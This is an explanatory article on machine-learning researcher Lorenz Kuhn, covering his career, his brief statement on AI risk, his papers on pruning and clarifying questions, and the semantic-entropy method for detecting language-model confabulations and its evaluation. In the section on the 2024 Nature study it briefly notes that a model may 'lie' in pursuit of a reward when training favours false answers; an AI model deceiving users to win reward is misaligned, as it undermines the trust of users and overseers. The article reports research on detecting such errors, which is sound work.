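# Lorenz Kuhn and semantic entropy for detecting language-model confabulations

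## Lorenz Kuhn's career, his stated view of AI risk, and his papers on pruning and clarifying questions

Lorenz Kuhn is a machine-learning researcher whose main work is on detecting false answers from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so a reader who does not already know the answer has little way to tell them apart. As a doctoral student at Oxford, Kuhn was lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers differ in meaning when someone asks it the same question several times. He was also the third of four authors on a 2024 paper in *Nature* that used the measure to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. He later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI.

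Kuhn was first author on two earlier papers about related problems. One describes a search for a property of a trained network that predicts how well it will do on new data. The other describes an attempt to get a language model to ask what a user means before it answers.

### Career

Kuhn holds a master's degree in computer science from ETH Zurich. His early research covered neural-network pruning, medical recommendation systems and medical information retrieval, according to the page *Lorenz Kuhn* on the website of OATML, Yarin Gal's machine-learning group in Oxford's computer science department. At the AI company Cohere, he worked on making very large language models more efficient, and at the Boston Consulting Group he worked on data-science projects. OATML lists him as a doctoral student from 2021 to 2024. His doctoral scholarship, the FHI DPhil Scholarship, was named after the Future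 of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on large-scale risks. The University of Oxford's page *Lorenz Kuhn* gives a leaving date of 16 January 2024, and OATML listed him among its alumni by June of that year. Neither page records that he received the doctorate.

By then he had moved towards reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's credits for o1, the first of these models, list Kuhn among the core contributors to reasoning research. An appendix to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes his role more specifically, crediting him by task for data preparation, with five other people, and evaluation, with three others.

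Evaluation was a large part of that project. The team simulated 12 contests from the programming site CodeForces, all held after the models' training data ended, and ran the full set of tests on each submission. The o1 model reached a rating of 1673, at the 89th percentile of competitors, and an early version of its successor o3 reached 2724, at the 99.8th. On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o3 scored 395.64 points out of 600, above the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal. A version of o1 built for the olympiad had scored 213 in the live contest. That system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem and grouped those whose outputs agreed, similar to how semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. But the appendix credits other people with that selection strategy, so the similarity isn't evidence of Kuhn's influence.

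Kuhn's latest role on record is from April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini and included Kuhn in a long alphabetical list of contributors. The list does not show who did what.

### His statement on AI risk

Kuhn explains why he cares about AI existential safety in four sentences on the page *Lorenz Kuhn*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He writes that highly capable AI systems seem plausible in the near future, and that they could do good but also significant harm if people develop them irresponsibly. He thinks that, even on fairly weak assumptions, such systems will probably be more powerful than humans "in some ways". If they are not sufficiently aligned with humans (roughly, if their behaviour does not fit what people want), he thinks the outcomes might be dangerous and unpredictable.

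This argument is cautious, since its premise requires only superiority in some respects and its conclusion is only that danger might follow. Kuhn gives no probability or date and does not describe how a catastrophe would happen. Little else from him on the subject is on record.

The same page lists three research interests relevant to existential safety. The first is scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems whose output is too abundant or too difficult for people to check by hand. Kuhn particularly mentions the automatic evaluation of language models. The others are uncertainty estimation in language models, which includes semantic entropy, and generalization in deep learning, the subject of his 2021 paper.

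### Pruning and generalization

A network generalizes well if it performs about as well on new data as on the data it trained on. Occam's razor suggests that simpler networks should generalize better, but simplicity is hard to define for a network. Many proposed measures count the network's parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts) or add up their sizes. These totals grow with the network, so the measures predict that larger networks will generalize worse than small ones, when they often generalize better.

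Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure that avoids this. Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero, and engineers had long known that many networks can lose a large share of their weights with no harm to performance. Prunability is the smallest fraction of weights that one can keep without hurting the training loss, a number for how badly the network's predictions fit its training data. More exactly, it is the smallest α for which

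L(network with fraction α of its weights kept) ≤ (1 + β) × L(original network)

where L is the training loss and β is a tolerance, which the authors set at 0.1. If a network can lose 80% of its weights before its training loss rises by more than 10%, its prunability is 0.2. Low values therefore mean simple networks. The computation starts by removing 98% of the weights and then removes fewer and fewer until the loss is back within the tolerance. The weights closest to zero go first, and nobody retrains the network in between. In a variant, the authors removed weights at random.

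Some theory points the same way. Kuhn and colleagues adapted an existing guarantee from learning theory to randomly pruned networks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected gap between a network's error on new data and its error on training data is at most

√[ ( ½(1 − a)‖w‖² + log(m/δ) + log c ) / 2(m − 1) ]

Here a is the fraction of weights removed, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, m is the number of training examples and c is the number of pruning levels tried. Removing more weights lowers the ceiling, but for many large networks it is still so high that it rules nothing out. The authors offer the formula as motivation for their experiments, which are the paper's main evidence.

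The main experiment used 324 convolutional networks, a type suited to images, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. The networks differed in width, depth, random starting point and several training settings. For each one, the authors computed prunability and the generalization gap, which is test error minus training error. They ranked the networks by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs of networks that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Prunability scored 0.65, meaning the two rankings agreed on about 82% of pairs. Using a fraction is essential, because the raw number of weights left after pruning scored only 0.04 on the same networks.

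The authors compare prunability with strong measures of other kinds. One estimates flatness by finding how much random noise can be added to the weights before the training loss rises. Another uses margins, the distances between training examples and the boundary at which the network would change its classification. A third sums the training losses over all of training to gauge how fast the network learned. The Frobenius norm represents the older measures based on the size of the weights.

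| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap, 324 networks | Average when one setting varies at a time | Rank correlation with test loss, double-descent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prunability | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Flatness (random noise) | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Margins | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Speed of training | 0.71 | 0.25 | −0.29 |
| Frobenius norm | −0.61 | −0.11 | 0.10 |

Prunability clearly outperformed flatness on the full set but did worse than margins, which take much more computation. In the second column, where only one setting varies at a time, its lead over flatness almost disappears. Most of prunability's remaining correlation comes from the dropout rate, where it is 0.70; it is 0.16 for width and about zero for data augmentation and weight decay. Dropout temporarily removes random parts of a network during training, so it trains fairly directly for the robustness that prunability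 measures. It is also a well-known way to improve generalization, so part of the correlation on the full set may reflect dropout acting on both quantities.

The last column comes from a harder test. In double descent, the test loss first falls as a network gets wider, then rises, then falls again. A measure that only grows or shrinks with size cannot follow that curve. The authors trained networks of 32 different widths on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the picture collection, and found that prunability also followed a double descent. Its correlation with test loss was modest, at 0.36, but it was the highest of the measures they tried. A measure designed with double descent in mind scored −0.02. For test error, prunability's correlation was only 0.13, while margins reached 0.43. Margins also did better on a second network design.

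Prunability might just be a form of flatness, since pruning disturbs the weights and flatness shared more information with prunability than any other rival measure did. The authors compared pruning a set of weights with adding random noise of the same size to the same weights. Pruning usually increased the training loss more. In one network, pruning also improved the test loss, which noise never did, but this improvement did not recur in the second network.

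None of this establishes that a network generalizes well because it is prunable. To look for a causal link, the authors checked how much each measure reveals about the generalization gap with up to two training settings held fixed. Prunability scored 0.03 and margins 0.18, and the authors concluded that a direct causal link was somewhat less likely for prunability. A more telling experiment would train networks to be prunable and see whether they generalized better. The authors say that optimizing for a good measure should improve generalization, and they cite dropout as encouraging evidence, but they only measured networks after training.

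### Sampling and AUROC

Kuhn's later papers concern language models, and two ideas recur in all of them. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This is sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

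p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The other idea is AUROC, a way to grade a warning score that is meant to be high for wrong answers and low for right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. With three wrong answers and two right ones there are six such pairs, and a score that orders five of them correctly has an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a high value does not determine the score above which a user should reject an answer.

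### CLAM: asking before answering

Ambiguous questions sometimes lead to wrong answers. Someone who wants to know when the astronaut Alan Bean landed on the moon might type "When did he land on the moon?" A person would ask who "he" is, but the language models of 2022 usually assumed one meaning and answered.

In *CLAM* (short for "clarify if ambiguous"), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) built a procedure to change this without further training the model. The model receives a few sample questions, each labelled as ambiguous or not, followed by the user's question with the label left blank. The probability that the model gives to "True" as the next token is the ambiguity score. If the question looks clear, the model answers it at once. If it looks ambiguous, the program adds a line about needing to ask a clarifying question first, and the model completes the text with one. The user replies, and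 the model answers using the whole exchange.

To test every step, the authors needed each question in both a clear and an ambiguous form. They took 200 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and made each one ambiguous by replacing a name with a pronoun or a specific phrase with a more general one. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" They called the resulting pairs Ambiguous TriviaQA.

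The pairs also removed the need for human volunteers. A second language model played the user, and its prompt included the clear version of the question so that it could supply the missing detail when asked. The authors argued that human trials of dialogue are expensive and hard to reproduce, and that research should move from fixed test sets towards processes that generate test data. This approach is close to the automatic evaluation that Kuhn lists among his safety interests.

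A correct answer earned 1 point and an incorrect one earned 0. The authors multiplied the score by 0.8 if the model had asked for clarification of a clear question. They compared CLAM with three baselines: the model with an ordinary question-answering prompt, the model with an added instruction to ask when a question is ambiguous, and a version that always asks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the main model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, over the clear and ambiguous questions together.

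| Method | No penalty | Multiplier 0.8 | Multiplier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 34.25 | 34.25 | 34.25 |
| Instruction to ask if ambiguous | 37.50 | 37.50 | 37.50 |
| Always ask | 53.50 | 48.25 | 40.37 |
| CLAM | 54.75 | 54.40 | 53.88 |

At the chosen penalty, CLAM gained about 20 percentage points over the ordinary prompt. Nearly all of that gain came from asking clarifying questions, rather than from choosing when to ask them. Without a penalty, CLAM leads the method that always asks by only 1.25 points, or five answers out of 400. The case for asking selectively therefore depends on how much a needless question inconveniences a user, and Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the value of 0.8 is arbitrary. The table does show that CLAM seldom incurred the penalty. The fall in its score as the penalty gets harsher corresponds to about seven clear questions that it queried needlessly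 and then answered correctly, compared with 105 for the method that always asks.

Instructing the model to ask for clarification added only about three points, because the model rarely followed the instruction. Yet the same model could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones when asked to label them. CLAM's score did well on all four data sets by AUROC, which here measured how well a score separated ambiguous questions from clear ones, while the ordinary prompt stayed near 0.5. The authors guessed that the model rarely asked because its training text contained few conversations with clarifying questions, but they did not test this.

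They also checked the separate steps by hand. On the trivia questions, the model asked a suitable clarifying question 84% of the time. When it failed, it mostly repeated the user's question or asked for an unrelated detail. The simulated user gave a correct clarification in 98.8% of cases. That figure fell to 67.7% on another data set, where one name could refer to two different things, because the simulated user sometimes gave a detail that was true of both. This kind of automatic evaluation can therefore lower a model's score because of the simulated user's mistakes.

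Results may well be weaker outside the laboratory. A pronoun that refers to nobody makes ambiguity easy to detect, and the sample questions in the detection prompt had the same artificial style as the test questions. Real users also answer clarifying questions less reliably than a program that has the full question. The authors tested detection on real search queries, but that collection has no reference answers, so they could not measure whether asking clarifying questions led to better answers.

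Both models in the study belong to the GPT-3 family and predate ChatGPT. The results show how those systems behaved in 2022. They don't show how often current assistants ask a clarifying question before answering.

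## How semantic entropy is computed, and its first test in 2023

A language model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris" on one run and "It's Paris" on the next. The model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, so it treats these as two different answers. An uncertainty measure computed directly from those probabilities counts this difference in wording as uncertainty, even though both answers mean the same thing. Earlier research on uncertainty mostly avoided this problem because it dealt with tasks such as image classification, where the possible outputs exclude one another, rather than with ordinary language, where almost every statement has paraphrases.

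In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed measuring how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. Their method works on a single existing model and needs no further training and no labelled examples of errors.

### Entropy over meanings

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. An outcome with probability p has the value −log p, which is close to zero for a likely outcome and large for an unlikely one. Entropy is the average of these values, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and log k for k equally likely outcomes. Logarithms here and below are natural.

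Semantic entropy applies this to meanings. The probability of a meaning c, given a question x, is the total probability of all the answers s that express it:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every answer s with meaning c

The semantic entropy is then

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over every meaning c

The paper illustrates this with three possible answers to the question about France, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", no two mean the same, so the semantic entropy equals the ordinary entropy, which is 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230, or about 0.94. If the second answer is instead "It's Paris", the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, because the three strings have the same probabilities as before. But the first two answers now share one meaning with probability 0.9, so the semantic entropy falls to 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33.

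### Sampling and clustering

The method works from a sample of answers because there is no list of every possible wording. First, the program sends the model the same question several times (ten in most of the experiments) and records each answer with its token probabilities.

Next, the program sorts the answers into semantic clusters, or groups that mean the same thing. It puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, a test called bidirectional entailment. If the question is where the Louvre is, "Paris" implies "France" but "France" does not imply "Paris", so the two go into separate clusters. The program attaches the question to each answer before comparing them, because "Paris" by itself is not a statement and implies nothing.

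A smaller language model called DeBERTa makes these judgements. After its general training, it was trained further on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by how they relate, to classify each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing cluster. An answer joins a cluster if DeBERTa returns "entailment" in both directions, and starts a new one if no cluster fits. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, each in two directions, and usually far fewer because most answers fall into a few clusters.

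Kuhn and colleagues checked this step by hand on 300 samples from each of their two data sets. DeBERTa's classification matched the human label for 92.7% of the samples from TriviaQA, the trivia collection also used for CLAM, and 95.5% of those from CoQA, a collection of conversations about short passages.

In the last step, the program adds up the probabilities within each cluster and computes an entropy from the totals. The calculation differs between the 2023 and 2024 papers.

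### Length normalisation

One complication is that long answers have low probabilities. An answer of four tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of 0.41, while an answer of eight such tokens has a probability of 0.17. Longer answers therefore tend to raise the entropy even when each of their tokens is just as predictable. Length normalisation corrects for this by replacing the log-probability of an answer with its average per token:

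(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | question, earlier tokens), for an answer of N tokens

Both answers in the example then count as 0.8.

The correction assumes that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which Kuhn and colleagues doubted was always true. The reference answers in TriviaQA are mostly a word or two, so a long answer there may be a sign that the model is uncertain. They applied the correction only in some cases, and found that it made a large difference on CoQA and none on TriviaQA. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it throughout their later *Nature* paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), while conceding that it has "little theoretical justification".

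### Estimating the entropy from a few answers

The definition of semantic entropy weights each meaning by its probability. The estimator in the 2023 paper does not. It takes the clusters found in the sample, C₁ to Cₖ, and averages −log p over them equally:

SE(x) ≈ −(1/k) × Σ log p(Cᵢ | x)

The paper's own example suggests that this estimator of the entropy is biased, although the paper calls it unbiased. It does not apply the formula to the merged Paris case, in which the two clusters have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The formula would give (0.105 + 2.303)/2, or about 1.20, whereas the true entropy is 0.33.

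Averaging −log p over the sampled answers gives the right value, because likely meanings come up more often. Ten draws from this distribution would typically give nine answers meaning Paris and one meaning London, and the average over all ten would be 0.33. The 2023 formula counts each cluster once, however many answers it contains, so a rare meaning has as much influence as a common one.

This can rank questions in the wrong order, and AUROC depends on that order. A model split evenly between two meanings has a semantic entropy of 0.69, and the 2023 formula also gives 0.69. The formula therefore ranks the even split as less uncertain than the Paris case, in which the model puts 90% of its probability on one answer. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (2024), Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues called the 2023 estimator improper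 and reported better results when they weighted each cluster by its estimated probability. The 2023 results may therefore understate how well semantic entropy works when computed as defined.

Farquhar and colleagues weight the clusters too. They first rescale the cluster totals so that they add up to 1:

P(Cᵢ | x) = p(Cᵢ | x) / Σ p(Cⱼ | x), summed over all the clusters found

SE(x) ≈ −Σ P(Cᵢ | x) log P(Cᵢ | x)

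Rescaling gives the correct value of 0.33 on the merged Paris example. It is necessary because length-normalised values are no longer true probabilities. Two different answers in the same cluster that each count as 0.8 would total 1.6, whose −log is negative. Without length normalisation, the totals are usually too low, because a sample rarely contains every wording of a meaning. The probabilities of the sampled wordings therefore add up to only a lower bound on the meaning's probability. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses this fact in a more elaborate estimator. Rescaling in effect assumes that the missing probability is divided among the clusters in the same proportions as the probability already counted.

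In their 2024 paper, Farquhar and colleagues also introduced discrete semantic entropy, which does not use token probabilities. It estimates the probability of each meaning by its share of the sampled answers. If ten answers fall into clusters of six, three and one, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the estimated entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90. Anyone who can ask a model the same question ten times can compute this, even if the company running it does not release its probabilities. The team found that it performed about as well as the standard version.

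The discrete version's weakness is that a small sample misses rare meanings. With ten answers, the score can never exceed log 10, or 2.30, however many different answers the model could have given. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), McCabe and colleagues showed that same year that both the discrete version and a simple count of the clusters underestimate semantic entropy. The weighted and discrete versions both remain in use. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) presents both and calls the discrete one cluster-assignment entropy.

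### The 2023 experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy could predict which of a model's answers were wrong. They used OPT, a family of openly available models similar in design to GPT-3, in four sizes from 2.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. They took about 8,000 questions from each of two data sets, TriviaQA and CoQA. For TriviaQA, the prompt included ten sample questions with short answers but no source text. For CoQA, it included the relevant passage and the earlier questions and answers in the conversation.

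For each question, Kuhn and his colleagues generated one main answer, which they graded, and ten sampled answers, from which they computed the uncertainty. They mainly compared semantic entropy with length-normalised entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer. The table gives results for the largest model.

| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Main answers graded correct | 50.6% | 82.3% |
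| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC, length-normalised entropy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, number of clusters | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Average clusters when the main answer was right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average clusters when it was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |

Semantic entropy was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones on both data sets, and the cluster counts explain why. When OPT got a trivia question wrong, its ten answers had about twice as many different meanings as when it got one right. On TriviaQA, simply counting the clusters worked almost as well as computing the entropy. Counting worked much worse on CoQA, where most questions produced only one or two clusters, so the counts barely differed between questions.

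The improvement over length-normalised entropy is modest, at 0.026 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on CoQA before rounding. In the paper's tests, it grew with the size of the model and the number of samples, though going beyond ten samples brought little further benefit. This growth fits the explanation that duplicates make ordinary entropy perform worse, since more samples mean more paraphrases of the same answer.

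Semantic entropy beat P(True) by much more. To compute P(True), researchers show the model its own sampled answers, ask it whether a proposed answer is true, and use the probability of the word "True" as the score. The comparison was not quite fair to P(True), since the researchers who proposed it had used a 52-billion-parameter model and 20 worked examples in the prompt. Kuhn and colleagues used models with at most 30 billion parameters and had room for only ten examples.

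The results also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. At a low temperature the ten answers are nearly identical and reveal little, while raising it makes them more varied but less accurate. The best setting on both data sets was 0.5. At 1.5, many of the answers on CoQA were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, DeBERTa's clustering accuracy fell to 61%, and length-normalised entropy performed better than semantic entropy. Earlier work had used a temperature of 1.0 for ordinary entropy, so using 0.5 also improved the competing methods. The 2024 study used 1.0 again and did not find the method very sensitive to such details.

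### Grading by word overlap

All these AUROC figures depend on knowing which answers were right. Grading 16,000 answers by hand was impractical, so Kuhn and his coauthors used Rouge-L, a score designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, and compares its length with the lengths of the two answers. They counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3.

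*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how this rule can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. In the first, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The reference answer was just "1813". Only one of the reply's twelve words matches, so it scores about 0.15 and fails. When the reference is a single word, any correct answer of six or more words fails. In the second example, the reference was "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes". Half the words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.5 and passes.

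In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that random grading errors pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any of them, but that errors related to the uncertainty score distort the ranking. Rouge-L's errors are related to many uncertainty scores through answer length. Rouge-L marks long answers down and these scores rise with length, so they appear to detect errors when they are partly detecting long answers.

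Janiak and colleagues measured the effect on newer models. They twice graded the answers that a Llama model and a Mistral model gave to three question sets, once with Rouge-L at the same 0.3 threshold and once using GPT-4o mini to judge their meaning. The table shows the average AUROC of several methods when the models were given no example answers. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a single answer are, and Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal states differ between sampled answers.

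| Method | Llama, Rouge-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, Rouge-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

When Rouge-L grades the answers, answer length is the best error detector in the table. It reaches 0.908 for Mistral, mostly because of how Rouge-L grades. On one question set, Rouge-L passed only 7.8% of Mistral's answers, while the judge passed 39.0%. With the judge as grader, length drops to about 0.64 and semantic entropy comes first for both models. Semantic entropy's score fell by 0.07 on Mistral and rose slightly on Llama, and the paper describes it as the most stable of the methods tested. The paper also says that simple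 measures of length can match or exceed semantic entropy, which is true on some individual question sets but not on the averages for either model.

The judge makes mistakes too. On 200 answers, its agreement score with human graders was 0.72, against 0.14 for Rouge-L. But the researchers deliberately picked answers on which the judge and Rouge-L disagreed, so Rouge-L does better on ordinary answers than its score suggests.

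Kuhn and colleagues had anticipated the objection and graded 200 answers from each data set by hand. The automatic grades matched theirs on 96% of the TriviaQA answers and 89% of the CoQA answers. They also repeated the analysis with other grading rules: a stricter threshold of 0.5, a version of Rouge that ignores word order, and exact matching. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.828 and 0.835, always at least 0.02 above that of length-normalised entropy. On CoQA, its lead shrank from 0.014 to 0.002 under exact matching, which Kuhn's team considered too strict for that data set.

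These checks are reassuring for TriviaQA. The alternative rules all compare words, so they may share a bias, but the comparison with human grades can rule that out, at least roughly. The sample answers in the prompt also encouraged OPT to reply in a word or two, and Rouge-L is most reliable on answers that short. The CoQA result is less certain because the answers are longer and the 11% error rate in the grades is large compared with a lead of 0.014.

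The closest later test supports the 2023 finding. When Janiak and colleagues ran TriviaQA with sample answers in the prompt, switching from Rouge-L to the judge raised semantic entropy's score from 0.800 to 0.849 on Llama and from 0.741 to 0.765 on Mistral. In this test, Rouge-L's word-overlap grading had obscured semantic entropy's advantage over length-normalised entropy. Under Rouge-L the two were level on Llama and semantic entropy was slightly behind on Mistral, but under the judge it led by 0.02 and 0.07 respectively.

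Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, found a similar pattern using human grades for four models. Grading errors tended to lower the measured performance of the best methods most. Semantic entropy was not always among the best methods. On 100 TriviaQA questions answered by a Llama model, it ranked fourth of seven under human grading and about the same under the most accurate automatic graders. Rouge-L at 0.3 was only a middling grader on those answers, yet 28% of the 67 uncertainty papers they surveyed graded by word overlap.

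For the main experiments in their 2024 *Nature* study, Farquhar, Kuhn and their colleagues switched from word overlap to GPT-4 for grading answers. The models answered in full sentences, which share too few words with a short reference answer for overlap to work.

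## The 2024 Nature study of confabulations, and the errors the method cannot detect

The 2023 paper treated all wrong answers alike. In the *Nature* study, Sebastian Farquhar (the first author), Jannik Kossen, Kuhn and Yarin Gal, all at OATML, separated wrong answers by cause and aimed to detect one kind, confabulations.

### Confabulations and other errors

A confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws in sampling. In the study's example, a model is asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Someone who asks only once cannot tell that another run would have given a different answer.

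Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from false answers with three other causes. A model may repeat a common misconception every time because it learned it from its training data. It may "lie" in pursuit of a reward, if training has favoured false answers of some kind. Or it may reason or generalize badly in a systematic way. The authors think it is unhelpful that people call all of these hallucinations, because the mechanisms differ.

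Part of the method's success is unsurprising, since confabulated answers vary by definition and the method measures variation. The experiments matter because they show how well this measure predicts the errors models actually make.

### The main experiment

The team used five question sets: TriviaQA; SQuAD, which covers general knowledge; BioASQ, on the life sciences; NQ-Open, drawn from real Google searches; and SVAMP, elementary mathematical word problems. They withheld the passages that accompany some questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. They tested six models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct and one of Mistral Instruct.

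Each model answered 400 test questions from each set in single, complete sentences. For each question, it gave one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which GPT-4 graded against the reference answer, and ten more at a temperature of 1, which the team used to compute the entropy. The team used GPT-3.5 instead of DeBERTa to decide which answers meant the same, because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. The table gives averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Naive entropy is the length-normalised entropy of the 2023 paper, and the trained classifier predicts errors from the model's internal state.

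| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.10 higher than naive entropy, compared with 0.026 higher on TriviaQA in 2023. Longer answers are one likely reason, because a full sentence can be worded in many more ways than a reply of one or two words. The team had also changed the estimator. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in the study's accompanying blog post that they had fixed bugs in the 2023 code that had made the earlier results "much worse than they would have been otherwise".

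Semantic entropy's average score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, and the authors thought it might become more competitive for very capable, honest models on subjects they understand well.

The largest LLaMA model described a different function each time it was asked what a protein called STARD10 does, and semantic entropy correctly marked the answer as a probable confabulation. But when the model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". GPT-3.5 counted these as different meanings, so the method gave a correct answer a high entropy score.

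The authors regard their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the grading counts every wrong answer, including kinds the method was never meant to catch. They also infer that confabulations are a main category of real errors, because the trained classifier can detect other kinds too and still did worse than semantic entropy. That inference is weak, since the classifier may just be a poor detector. The authors did not sort the wrong answers by cause, so the share that were confabulations is unknown.

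### Rejecting uncertain answers

A system can use the score to refuse the questions with the highest entropy. Rejection accuracy is the share of correct answers among the questions it still answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the system rejects the 20 most uncertain, of which 16 would have been wrong. It then gets 56 of the remaining 80 right, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. The study summarises the accuracies at every cut-off in one number, the area under the rejection accuracy curve. Semantic entropy also scored highest on this measure. Unlike AUROC, the measure depends heavily on the model's accuracy before any rejection.

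The trained classifier needs questions with known answers. It learns which patterns in the model's final hidden state, a list of numbers from inside the network, accompany wrong answers. This works only if the same patterns hold for new questions. When the team trained the classifier on one question set and tested it on another, its performance fell. Semantic entropy uses no labelled examples, so it cannot overfit to one kind of question.

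Semantic entropy's advantage on familiar questions depends on the model. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy with a similar classifier on TriviaQA, using four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy scored higher with Llama (0.884 to 0.813) and Ministral (0.823 to 0.750), the two tied with Gemma at 0.752, and the classifier scored higher with Qwen (0.888 to 0.844).

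### Checking a biography claim by claim

A paragraph contains many claims, and two versions of it may agree on some and differ on others. Generating each sentence again does not solve this, because the new sentence may be about something else, such as the person's profession when the original was about family. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions. Their test, called FactualBio, has six steps:

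1. GPT-4 writes short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere.
2. GPT-4 splits the biographies into 150 factual claims. The researchers check each one by hand and find 45 false.
3. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
4. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt includes the biography up to that point.
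5. A program groups the three new answers and the original claim by meaning, and computes their discrete semantic entropy.
6. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

If a biography says that someone was born in Leeds, one question might be where she was born. If the new answers are Leeds, York and Leeds, three of the four items, counting the original claim, agree and the entropy is 0.56. Four different places would give the maximum, 1.39. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, so the team assigned the maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained a word or phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

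Semantic entropy scored higher than both baselines in this test on AUROC and on the area under the rejection accuracy curve. The first baseline was to ask GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The second was a version of P(True) that repeated its question ten times and used the share of "yes" answers, because GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time.

P(True) narrowly overtook semantic entropy once the system had rejected 20% of the claims. Because 30% of the claims were false, even a perfect detector would have to reject more than 20% to remove them all. P(True) might therefore work slightly better for someone who wanted to remove most of the false claims from a biography, but a narrow lead on 150 claims could easily be chance. The authors say that most of their procedure's errors come from the questions, which sometimes don't address the main point of the claim.

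### Using language models to check language models

In the main experiment, one language model wrote the answers, a second grouped them and a third graded them. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University, called this "fighting fire with fire" in a commentary published alongside the study. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*, which carries the publisher's press release, she added that evaluating such a method with a language model "does seem circular, and might be biased".

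Bias could arise because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed nearly the same task, deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. If both are too strict about dates, for example, GPT-3.5 will split matching answers into separate clusters and GPT-4 will mark a correct answer wrong. Semantic entropy would then appear to have predicted an error that never happened. Santilli and colleagues showed that related grading errors of this kind can distort a comparison.

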